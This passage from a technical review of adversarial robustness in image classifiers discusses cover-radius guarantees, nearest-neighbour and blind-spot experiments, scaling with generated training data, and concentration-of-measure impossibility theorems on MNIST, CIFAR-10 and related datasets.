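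In 2021, Zhao and colleagues proposed also using the class gap to assess how reliable a classifier is. They divide the input space into cells small enough that each contains inputs of only one class. To calculate the chance that the classifier fails on the next input, they multiply the probability that the input falls in each cell by the share of that cell's inputs that the classifier gets wrong, then add the results.

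This works well when there are few cells and each contains plenty of data, but this is rare with high-dimensional images. Dividing MNIST's input space into cells 0.5 wide gives 2⁷⁸⁴ cells. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the probability that the next input lands in an unseen cell is roughly the share of inputs so far that are alone in their cells. With so many cells, nearly every digit is probably alone, so almost all of the probability would be in cells nobody has examined. The assessment would then have to rely on assumptions about how errors in one cell relate to errors in another.

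### The nearest-neighbour test on MNIST

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared nearest neighbours with neural networks on MNIST. They used the basic iterative method to alter test images to fool each network, then gave the same images to a nearest-neighbour classifier. Nearest neighbours did much better than an ordinarily trained network. They did about as well as the Madry network for perturbations up to 0.3, the budget used in its training. At 0.5, nearest neighbours kept the 78% accuracy mentioned earlier, while the Madry network's accuracy was 0%.

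Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also built an attack on nearest-neighbour classifiers. It repeatedly finds the training images closest to the altered image, then moves the altered image away from those with the right label and towards the others. It fooled the nearest-neighbour classifier but not the Madry network.

They conclude that the two make different errors, and suggest that several classifiers combined might be more robust than any one of them. Their results don't test this, because each attack targeted only one classifier. An adversary who knew about the combination could look for images that fool every classifier in it.

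The theorem can't explain how well nearest neighbours did, even at a budget of 0.3, because δ would have to be below 0.137 and it is at least 0.812. The resistance of nearest neighbours to borrowed attacks on this dataset is therefore not evidence of a good cover.

### Blind spots

If thin coverage causes adversarial examples, they should be easier to find around test images that are far from the training set. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this on adversarially trained networks in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*. They considered pixel distance a poor guide to how similar two images are, so they measured distance in a network's features, the numbers that one of its later layers computes from an image. For each test image, they averaged the ℓ2 distance to the five nearest training images. They then attacked every test image that the network had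 classified correctly.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy without attack | Attacks that succeed | Average distance to training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 86.1% | 6.4% | 0.42 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.2% | 9.7% | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.0% | 37.9% | 0.67 |

Within each dataset, the attacks tended to succeed more often on images farther from the training set, whether distance was measured using features from an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one. Across datasets, CIFAR-10 has both the largest distances and the weakest robustness. Fashion-MNIST and MNIST don't fit this pattern, but a measure of the difference between the distributions of training and test images puts all three datasets in the expected order.

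The correlation doesn't prove that distance causes the failures. An image far from the training set may also be unusual or ambiguous, which would put it close to a decision boundary no matter how many training images there were.

Zhang and colleagues then made new test images that they expected the training set to cover poorly. They multiplied every pixel value by a factor α slightly below 1, which lowers the contrast, and sometimes added a constant β, which makes the background greyer. People can still read these digits easily. Zhang and colleagues call such images "blind spots" because the network classifies them correctly, but small changes to them easily cause it to make mistakes.

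The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results for the Madry network on MNIST. Lower contrast makes a digit easier to alter, so they also reported results for a stricter budget of 0.3α, which the table uses. The last column adds this budget to the largest change the transformation makes to any pixel, to give the maximum distance between the final image and the original digit.

| α | β | Accuracy without attack | Attacks that succeed | Largest total change |
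|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 98.2% | 9.7% | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 98.3% | 15.2% | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 98.4% | 52.3% | 0.34 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 98.4% | 82.45% | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 98.5% | 82.5% | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 98.5% | 95.45% | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 0.51 |

The success rate rises with the total change. This still holds when we include the results for the full budget of 0.3, such as the 75.2% success rate for α = 0.9 and β = 0, where the total change is 0.35. The simplest explanation is that the network withstands changes of up to about 0.3 from an ordinary digit but few larger ones. Changing the contrast uses up part of this distance before the attack begins.

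The safe-radius condition, δ + ε ≤ ρ, would predict this failure. Low-contrast digits are legitimate inputs, so they belong to the class supports, but they are some distance from every ordinary digit. A network trained for a budget of 0.3 can't also cover that distance when the attack itself is nearly 0.3. Training on digits with varied contrast would probably fix this weakness. Zhang and colleagues agree that such augmentation can remove some blind spots, but argue that nobody can list all of them for high-dimensional data.

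For α = 0.7 and β = 0, 82% of the attacks succeeded, even though the altered digits were almost as close to the training set in the network's feature space as the originals were. A coverage test based on a network's own features can therefore miss changes that an adversary can exploit.

The same experiments also show that networks can be robust where the training set has no coverage. On CIFAR-10, at least 82% of test images are at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.220 or more from every training image of their class, far outside the balls of radius 0.031 used in adversarial training. Yet 62% of the attacks on correctly classified test images failed. The cover theorem doesn't explain why robustness partly carries over to new images.

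### Does more data close the gap?

Since 2021, the most successful way to make CIFAR-10 classifiers more robust has been to add generated images to their training data. Researchers train a diffusion model on the 50,000 real training images and use it to generate millions of new labeled images. They then adversarially train the classifier on a mix of both.

The gain is large. In a 2025 conference paper, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues compared different mixtures while keeping the other settings the same. They used projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255 as the attack.

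| Share of generated images | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Even without any real images, the classifier was much more robust than one trained only on real images.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and varied the quality of the images. They then fitted a formula to the error under attack. For perfect generated images, it is

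loss = A/P^α + B/n^β + E,

where P is the number of parameters, n is the number of images, and the other letters are constants. More parameters and images shrink the first two terms, but E remains however large both become.

They used this formula to choose the size of the network and the dataset, and reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, up from a previous record of 71.1%. The formula predicts that accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

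Later records have risen slowly. Wu and colleagues reached 75.0% by replacing the usual convolutional network with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. Their result doesn't seem to have displaced the older one on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed Bartoldson and colleagues' network first for CIFAR-10.

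### Why the remaining errors may not all be errors

Bartoldson and colleagues also looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label the altered images. They judged 727 invalid, meaning the image no longer clearly showed its original class. For 39% of these, most of the human labelers chose the same wrong class as the network.

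If people labeled all the valid images correctly, their average accuracy on all 10,000 images would be 90.5%, close to the level at which the formula predicts networks will stop improving. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The study is small, and its participants had a stake in the result, but many of the altered images shown in the paper are hard to label correctly.

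Suppose that a change of 8/255 turns a picture of a horse into one that people confidently call a dog. If the altered picture could also occur as a real photograph of a dog, the gap between horses and dogs is at most 8/255, or 0.031. The closest training images of different classes are 0.211 apart, nearly seven times as far. D would then be smaller than 2ε, so the theorem would give no guarantee at this budget for any training set.

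However, the altered pictures might not be possible photographs, because they could contain faint patterns that people ignore but no camera would produce. The class gap could then still be large, but the rule that every point in the tube keeps its original label would conflict with human judgement.

### Coverage or better features?

Generated images could help by filling the spaces between the real ones. If they look like real members of their class, they belong to its support, and adding them can only reduce δ. The reduction is probably too small to matter.

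Fifty million images are 1,000 times as many as the original training set. The lower estimates of CIFAR-10's intrinsic dimension k range from 13 to 26. If the cover radius δ shrinks like n^(−1/k), the extra images would divide it by 1.7 for k = 13 and by 1.3 for k = 26. Starting from 0.220, the lowest value that the nearest-neighbour errors allow, δ would fall to between 0.13 and 0.17. Reaching 0.075, the safer of the two limits for CIFAR-10, would take over a million times as many images as the original training set for k = 13, and over a trillion times as many for k = 26.

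The generator was also trained only on the same 50,000 photographs. It can combine what they show in new ways, but it has no direct information about kinds of images missing from them. If the original training set contains no cars in fog, the generated one may not either.

Some of the recent gains came from training longer, without any new images. With 50 million generated images, Wu and colleagues improved a smaller vision transformer from 71.3% to 72.5% by training it three times as long, and a larger one from 72.2% to 75.0% by training it five times as long. Longer training doesn't change the distance between a test image and the nearest training image.

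A diffusion model computes its own features of an image while removing noise from it. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained classifiers to produce similar features, in addition to training them on generated images. Adding this feature training consistently improved both ordinary and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They also studied the effect of the generated images alone, and concluded that these images lead the classifier to learn low-rank features, which vary in relatively few directions and generalise well.

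So the evidence mostly favours better features over a closer cover in pixel space. One could test this directly, with comparatively little compute, by adding the 50 million generated images to a nearest-neighbour classifier and measuring how much its accuracy on the real test images rises above 35.5%.

Outside adversarial training, more data helps only a little. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image classifiers, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, against attacks that used random noise, geometric masks, artistic renditions and other changes that leave the subject recognisable. On average, ten times as much training data lowered the success rate of these attacks by 3.2 percentage points, and a model ten times as large lowered it by 13.4.

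By the first of these figures, going from the smallest dataset to the largest lowers the success rate by about 13 points. Model size may explain part of that drop, because the larger datasets tended to go with larger models. A family of models trained on a carefully selected dataset did best, slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as many images. Most of these changes go far outside any small ε-tube, so the study doesn't test the theorem. But it suggests that the number of images is a poor measure of how well they cover the inputs that matter.

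### Covers in a learned feature space

If pixel distances make a cover too expensive, we could measure distances between features instead. As with the embeddings described earlier, a budget of ε in the input then becomes a budget of up to Lε in the features, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. A nearest-neighbour classifier that compares features is therefore robust if

δ_g < D_g − 2Lε,

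where δ_g is the cover radius and D_g the class gap, both measured between features. Dividing by L gives

δ_g/L < D_g/L − 2ε.

The network can't stretch any distance by more than a factor of L, so D_g/L is at most D. Features therefore can't give the classifier more room than the original class gap, but they can make the cover much easier to achieve by removing differences within a class.

The two circles of radius 1 and 3 are an extreme example. If the only feature is the distance from the centre, then L = 1, and every point has the feature value 1 on the inner circle and 3 on the outer circle. One training point per class makes δ_g zero, and D_g is still 2, so the classifier is robust to every budget below 1 with only two training points. In the original space, 32 points guaranteed robustness only up to 0.8.

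Real networks achieve the easier cover but not the small Lipschitz constant. Park and colleagues ran nearest neighbours on the features that CIFAR-10 networks compute just before the final layer. They generated the attacked images by running projected gradient descent against the networks themselves, with a budget of 8/255. In the table, TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances ordinary accuracy against robustness.

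| Training method | Nearest neighbours, no attack | Nearest neighbours, attacked | Network, no attack | Network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% | 0% | 92.9% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 81.8% | 47.8% | 83.8% | 49.2% |
| TRADES | 81.2% | 49.3% | 80.8% | 51.2% |

Ordinary training raises nearest-neighbour accuracy from about 35% on pixels to 93% on features, so most test images are closest in feature space to a training image of their own class. But the attack moves the features of every correctly classified image so far that their nearest neighbour belongs to another class. Lε is too large for the cover to protect against the attack, even though it is good enough without an adversary.

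Replacing the network's last layer with nearest neighbours therefore offers little protection by itself. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary network and its nearest-neighbour version gave the same label to 96.5% of unaltered images and 99.99% of attacked ones. The measured accuracy of the nearest-neighbour version under attack is an upper limit, because an attack aimed directly at that classifier might lower it further.

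A nearest-neighbour classifier using the output of the network's first layer was about equally accurate with and without an attack, but its accuracy was low. With deeper layers, its accuracy on unaltered images rose towards the network's own, but it also became more like the network in failing under attack.

Park and colleagues tried to improve both the gap and the clustering with a training method that pulls the features of each class together and pushes different classes apart, even for attacked images. The smallest feature distance between a test image and a training image of another class was 3.67, up from 0.97 with ordinary adversarial training. The largest distance within a class fell from 22.7 to 18.1, and the network's accuracy under the same attack rose from 49.2% to 57.8%.

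We can't tell from these distances alone whether the theorem's condition is closer to being met, because it also depends on L, which grows with the distances if the network scales up its features. A guarantee would need a proven bound on L, and a class gap and cover radius that hold for all possible inputs, not just the test images.

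## Do proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable contradict the guarantee?

The proofs don't contradict the guarantee, because each one must assume either that the classifier already gets some possible inputs wrong or that a class spreads widely over the input space. Both assumptions are false when the training set covers the data closely enough and the gap between classes is wide enough.

### Concentration of measure

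A region with 1% of the surface can be far from most other places on an ordinary globe, but not on a high-dimensional sphere. The squared coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1 add up to 1, so in d dimensions each coordinate is typically about 1/√d in size, which is 0.045 for d = 500. Whichever direction we call north, about 97% of the surface is then within 0.1 of the equator.

A polar cap with 1% of the surface therefore reaches down to a height of only 0.104 above the equator. By symmetry, 99% of the surface lies above a height of −0.104, so 99% of all points are within about 0.21 of the cap. On a globe of radius 1, the corresponding distance is 2.74, which is almost the distance between the poles.

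An isoperimetric inequality shows that, among all sets with a given area, a cap leaves the most surface farther than any given distance from it. So every set with 1% of the 500-dimensional sphere's surface, however scattered, is within about 0.21 of 99% of the points. This is called concentration of measure. If a classifier gets 1% of such a sphere wrong, an adversary who can move inputs by 0.21 can turn nearly all of them into errors.

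### What the impossibility theorems assume

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a theorem that applies even to classifiers that make no errors on the data. The inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, with distances measured along the surface. Take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the sphere. Let V be the highest density of that class, compared with a class spread evenly over the sphere. Then the probability that a random input from the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε is at least

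1 − V · √(π/8) · e^(−(d−1)ε²/2).

The proof has four steps:

1. The classifier gives other labels to at least half of the sphere.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, all but a fraction √(π/8) · e^(−(d−1)ε²/2) of the sphere is within ε of that half.
3. An input from the class is safe only if it lies in the remaining fraction.
4. The probability of landing there is at most V times the fraction.

The last step works only if the class is spread out. For d = 500 and ε = 0.3, the safe fraction is about 10⁻¹⁰. If the class fills half of the sphere evenly, V is 2 and almost every input is vulnerable. If it fits into a ten-billionth of the sphere, V is at least 10¹⁰ and the formula gives a negative number, which is uninformative.

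The theorem also implies that if a classifier is correct on the whole tube at this budget, the entire class must lie in the safe fraction. The class then occupies at most about a ten-billionth of the sphere.

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie in a cube, not on a sphere. For the cube and the ℓ2 norm, the bound is 1 − U · e^(−πε²)/(2πε), where U is the highest density of the class. The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, a misprint that *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects. If a class fills the cube evenly, U is 1, and at least 99.3% of its inputs are misclassified or vulnerable at ε = 1. For comparison, the cube for 784-pixel images has a diagonal of length 28.

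The theorem is much weaker in ℓ∞. If a classifier's output depends only on whether one pixel is above 0.5, an ℓ∞ perturbation of at most 0.1 can change that output on just 20% of the cube, however many other pixels there are.

Data on a thin manifold have zero volume and infinite density, so the bound doesn't apply to them directly. Shafahi and colleagues suggest thickening the manifold with a little random noise and then attacking the noisy inputs. But the cover theorem applies to the noise and the attack combined, so a nearest-neighbour classifier stays correct as long as together they move an input by less than (D − δ)/2.

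Another family of theorems starts from the classifier's errors. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) restates a general version. If a classifier gets a share α of inputs wrong, an adversary who can move inputs by up to ε can turn every input within ε of an error into an error. The classifier's error under attack is therefore at least the smallest share of inputs that lie within ε of a set, taken over all sets that contain at least a share α of inputs.

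This argument works only if α is greater than zero. If the classifier makes no errors, the set of errors is empty, and no point is within ε of an empty set. The cover theorem proves that the set of errors within the tube is empty, so the concentration argument does not apply there.

### Small gaps and enormous covers

In a concentrated space, however, the cover theorem's conditions are hard to meet. Two classes that each take up 1% of the 500-dimensional sphere of radius 1 can be at most about 0.21 apart, so no classifier can withstand perturbations much larger than 0.1 on all of their inputs. With the 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet photograph, the largest possible gap falls to about 0.012.

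Putting each class on its own sphere allows a wider gap between the classes, but each class still fills its sphere, and covering it takes an astronomical number of points. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this case with two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, of radii 1 and 1.3. The classes are 0.3 apart, so the ideal boundary, a sphere of radius 1.15, withstands every ℓ2 perturbation smaller than 0.15.

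A ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on 50 million random points without repeats, made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. But a search along the inner sphere found misclassified points at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random starting point.

This distance is larger than half the gap between the classes, so an adversary who can leave the sphere could fool even the ideal classifier with a smaller step. The more important finding is that the network misclassifies some inputs that can really occur, although no errors appeared in 20 million random tests.

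Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d, where μ is the error rate on that sphere. Without the constant, this limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1%, 0.23 for one in 10 million and 0.41 for 10⁻²⁰. Reducing the error rate therefore moves the errors away very slowly, but the limit disappears if the error rate is exactly zero. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues incorrectly describe the result as covering even an optimal classifier.

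A simpler network did reach zero. Its hidden units square their inputs, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, with one coefficient for each of 500 perpendicular directions. The network classifies every point on both spheres correctly if every coefficient is between 1/1.3² = 0.59 and 1. To withstand a budget of 0.1, every coefficient has to be between 1/1.2² = 0.69 and 1/1.1² = 0.83.

After training on 50 million points, all 500 coefficients were in the wider range, so the network made no errors on either sphere. After training on a million points, it still made no errors in 20 million tests, but 325 of the coefficients were outside the range. The wrong coefficients cancel out for a typical input, but an adversary can choose an input for which they don't. The paper gives this network's error rate as about 10⁻²⁰, although a figure caption gives 10⁻¹¹ and 394 wrong coefficients for what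 seems to be the same experiment.

Ordinary training can undo a perfect solution. Gilmer and colleagues started from coefficients that were all in range. Further training lowered the average loss, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

The cover theorem can't explain the simpler network's success, because 50 million points come nowhere near covering the spheres. Even without an adversary, the nearest-neighbour condition requires δ to be below D = 0.3. The part of the inner sphere within 0.3 of a training point is a cap with an angular radius of θ = 2 · arcsin(0.15), or about 0.301. Its share of the sphere's area is approximately

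(sin θ)^(d−1) / (cos θ · √(2π(d−1))) = 0.2966⁴⁹⁹ / (0.955 · 56) ≈ 8 × 10⁻²⁶⁶.

A cover therefore needs more than 10²⁶⁵ points on the inner sphere alone, while the networks trained on about 25 million points there. At a budget of 0.1, δ must be below 0.1, so a cover needs more than 10⁵⁰⁰ points.

A nearest-neighbour classifier with the same 50 million points would do no better than guessing. A new point on the outer sphere would typically be about 1.61 from the closest outer training point but 1.44 from the closest inner one, so the classifier would label nearly everything "inner". The simpler network succeeds because its boundary has a suitable shape, so it needs only enough data to fix 500 coefficients.

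### Small volume and separation

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) gives a necessary condition and a sufficient condition on the data for a robust classifier to exist. It calls data that meet the necessary condition "concentrated", but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prefer "localised", to avoid confusion with concentration of measure.

The necessary condition applies when the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, away from its surface, and the adversary has an ℓ2 budget of ε. If a classifier's error under attack is at most η, then for at least one class, some set contains at least a fraction 1 − η of the inputs but has at most e^(−dε) times the volume of the region with that label.

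The proof bounds the volume of the safe inputs, which lie inside the region and at least ε from its boundary. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which relates the volumes of two sets to the volume of their sum, implies that the safe inputs make up at most (1 − ε)^d of the region's volume. For d = 784 and ε = 0.1, this fraction is about 10⁻³⁶.

Data can meet this condition without being thin or low-dimensional, since even a solid ball of radius 0.9 has only 10⁻³⁶ of the volume of a ball of radius 1. Meeting the condition therefore doesn't mean that a training set of practical size can cover the data.

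Two classes could occupy the same small set, so small volume isn't sufficient either, and Pal and colleagues add a separation condition. Suppose that each class has a set containing at least a share 1 − η of its inputs, and that at most a share γ of its inputs lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then there is a classifier whose error under attack is at most η + γ. It gives each set's label to everything within ε of the set, except where these regions overlap. If η and γ are both zero, this is the existence theorem for separated classes.

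Separation is also nearly necessary, as the formula of Głuch and Urbanke implies for two classes. With K equally common classes, let each class's set be the inputs on which a given classifier is safe. The condition then holds with η and γ both at most K times the classifier's error under attack. So whether a robust classifier exists depends on separation, and small volume is a consequence.

An example from the same paper shows that high robust accuracy doesn't require a strict gap between the classes. The first class lies around a point P on a high-dimensional sphere, at distances spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The classes touch, so D is zero and the cover theorem guarantees nothing. But if the boundary is at distance 0.1 from P and the budget is 0.01, an attack can push only 10% of the first class and almost none of the second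 across the boundary. If the classes are equally common, robust accuracy is about 95%.

The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because the first class has an unbounded density near P and the second class's label covers more than half of the sphere.

These conditions don't provide a way to find a robust classifier. For data near low-dimensional linear subspaces, Pal and colleagues construct a classifier that needs far fewer training points than a cover requires. It expresses an input as a combination of a few training points and predicts by a vote among their labels. As few as k training points can span a k-dimensional subspace. They guarantee only that the predicted label stays the same throughout a region around the input, not that it is correct.

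### How concentrated are real images?

Researchers can test whether concentration limits image classifiers by looking for a set that contains a given share of the images but has few other images within ε of it. If such a set exists, concentration alone doesn't force a classifier whose error rate equals that share to do badly under attack.

On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues used a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, as a hypothetical set of errors. They placed the boundary across the direction in which the digits vary most, so that 1% of digits were on the far side. The average ℓ2 distance from a digit to this half-space was 6.59, whereas the average distance to the nearest error of an ordinary network that got 0.7% of digits wrong was only 1.3. A sphere looks the same in every direction, but digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so the errors can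 be far from most digits.

Mahloujifar and colleagues searched more systematically. For ℓ∞ they used everything outside a collection of boxes around dense clusters of images, and for ℓ2 they used unions of balls. The table compares the best sets they found with trained networks that had similar ordinary error rates.

| Dataset and budget | Share of images in the set | Share within ε of the set | Trained network's error under attack |
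|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 52.96% |

In the first row, the network seems close to the limit. But a better search might find a set with fewer images nearby, so the third column can overstate the error that concentration makes unavoidable.

Mahloujifar and colleagues used a set containing about 6% of CIFAR-10 test images to estimate that concentration allows a robust accuracy of about 82% at a budget of 8/255. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) raised this estimate to above 93% by searching over half-spaces. The best networks reach about 75%, so concentration doesn't explain most of their errors.

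The 93% isn't a forecast of what classifiers can achieve, though. The search doesn't use the labels, but a real classifier also has to tell cats from dogs, and its errors may not fit neatly into a half-space. The estimate also assumes that the classifier makes some ordinary errors, because concentration sets no limit if it makes none.

### Does higher resolution make images harder to defend?

Higher dimension alone doesn't make adversarial examples harder to avoid. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by replacing each MNIST pixel with a b-by-b block of identical pixels. They proved that the ℓ2 perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier grows by exactly a factor of b, as do the distances between the images. D, δ and ε in the cover theorem grow by the same factor, so its condition doesn't change. Yet networks trained in the ordinary way became easier to fool on the enlarged digits,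 which must be a weakness of those networks.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues repeated the comparison with real photographs of seeds and food, and with AI-generated images. They first measured how localised each class is by calculating the volume of the smallest box that contains its images and is aligned with the directions in which they vary. For the seeds, the box's average side length (geometric mean) shrank from about 0.45 at 32 by 32 pixels to 0.05 at 96 by 96. With such small volumes, the cube theorem's bound is far below zero, so it predicts nothing.

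The measured volumes are rough estimates. Each seed class has only 300 photographs, but a 96-by-96 colour image has 27,648 values, so the researchers had to add about 100 altered copies of each photograph. A box around these copies can miss much of the true class. The measurement also doesn't test whether the classes are separated, which a robust classifier requires.

They then attacked 192 networks, covering four architectures, four training or defence methods and four resolutions for each of the three datasets. At higher resolutions, the attacks needed a smaller mean squared change per pixel value to succeed 90% of the time. Between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels, this change fell about sixfold for the most robust food classifiers and more than twentyfold for those trained on generated images.

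The total ℓ2 perturbation grew because the larger images have 39 times as many values. For the food classifiers, it rose from about 2.0 to 5.2, a factor of 2.6. Enlarging the images by duplicating pixels would have increased it by a factor of 6.25.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the networks cause this trend, but a simple construction suggests that the networks do. A classifier for 256-by-256 images could average each 4-by-4 block of pixels and pass the result to a network trained at 64 by 64. Averaging can't increase the mean squared change, so this classifier would be at least as robust per pixel as the small network, with about the same ordinary accuracy. Classifiers therefore don't have to become more fragile at higher resolution, although the networks that people train do.

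The same paper proves that, in high dimensions, forcing a particular wrong label takes only slightly more distortion than forcing a wrong label of any kind. That theorem also assumes that class densities stay bounded as resolution rises, but the researchers' own measurements contradict this assumption.

### Random networks

Proofs about particular networks don't always need assumptions about the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) considers untrained networks, whose weights are random. Rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the first layer's weights in the opposite direction, and random weights are equally likely in every orientation. A fixed input therefore behaves like a random point in a concentrated space, so it is probably close to a point with the opposite label.

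Suppose that the first layer connects to all d values of the input and that the activation functions are odd, meaning that reversing the sign of their input reverses the sign of their output. The theorem shows that, for any given input and any τ, some perturbation of at most τ/√(d − 2) times the input's length changes the label, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32). (It excludes the case where the network's output is exactly zero.) For a probability of 99%, τ has to be about 13. The perturbation is then up to 3.4% of the length of an ImageNet photograph, but as much as 47% of the length of an MNIST digit.

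In the version for convolutional networks, d is the number of values at each position in the image. A colour photograph has only three per pixel, so the theorem implies nothing about a network that takes ordinary pixels as input. Daniely also proves a version for ReLU networks of fixed depth, which again needs many values per position.

These results don't automatically apply to trained networks, because training changes the weights. They also don't limit what other classifiers can do on the same data.
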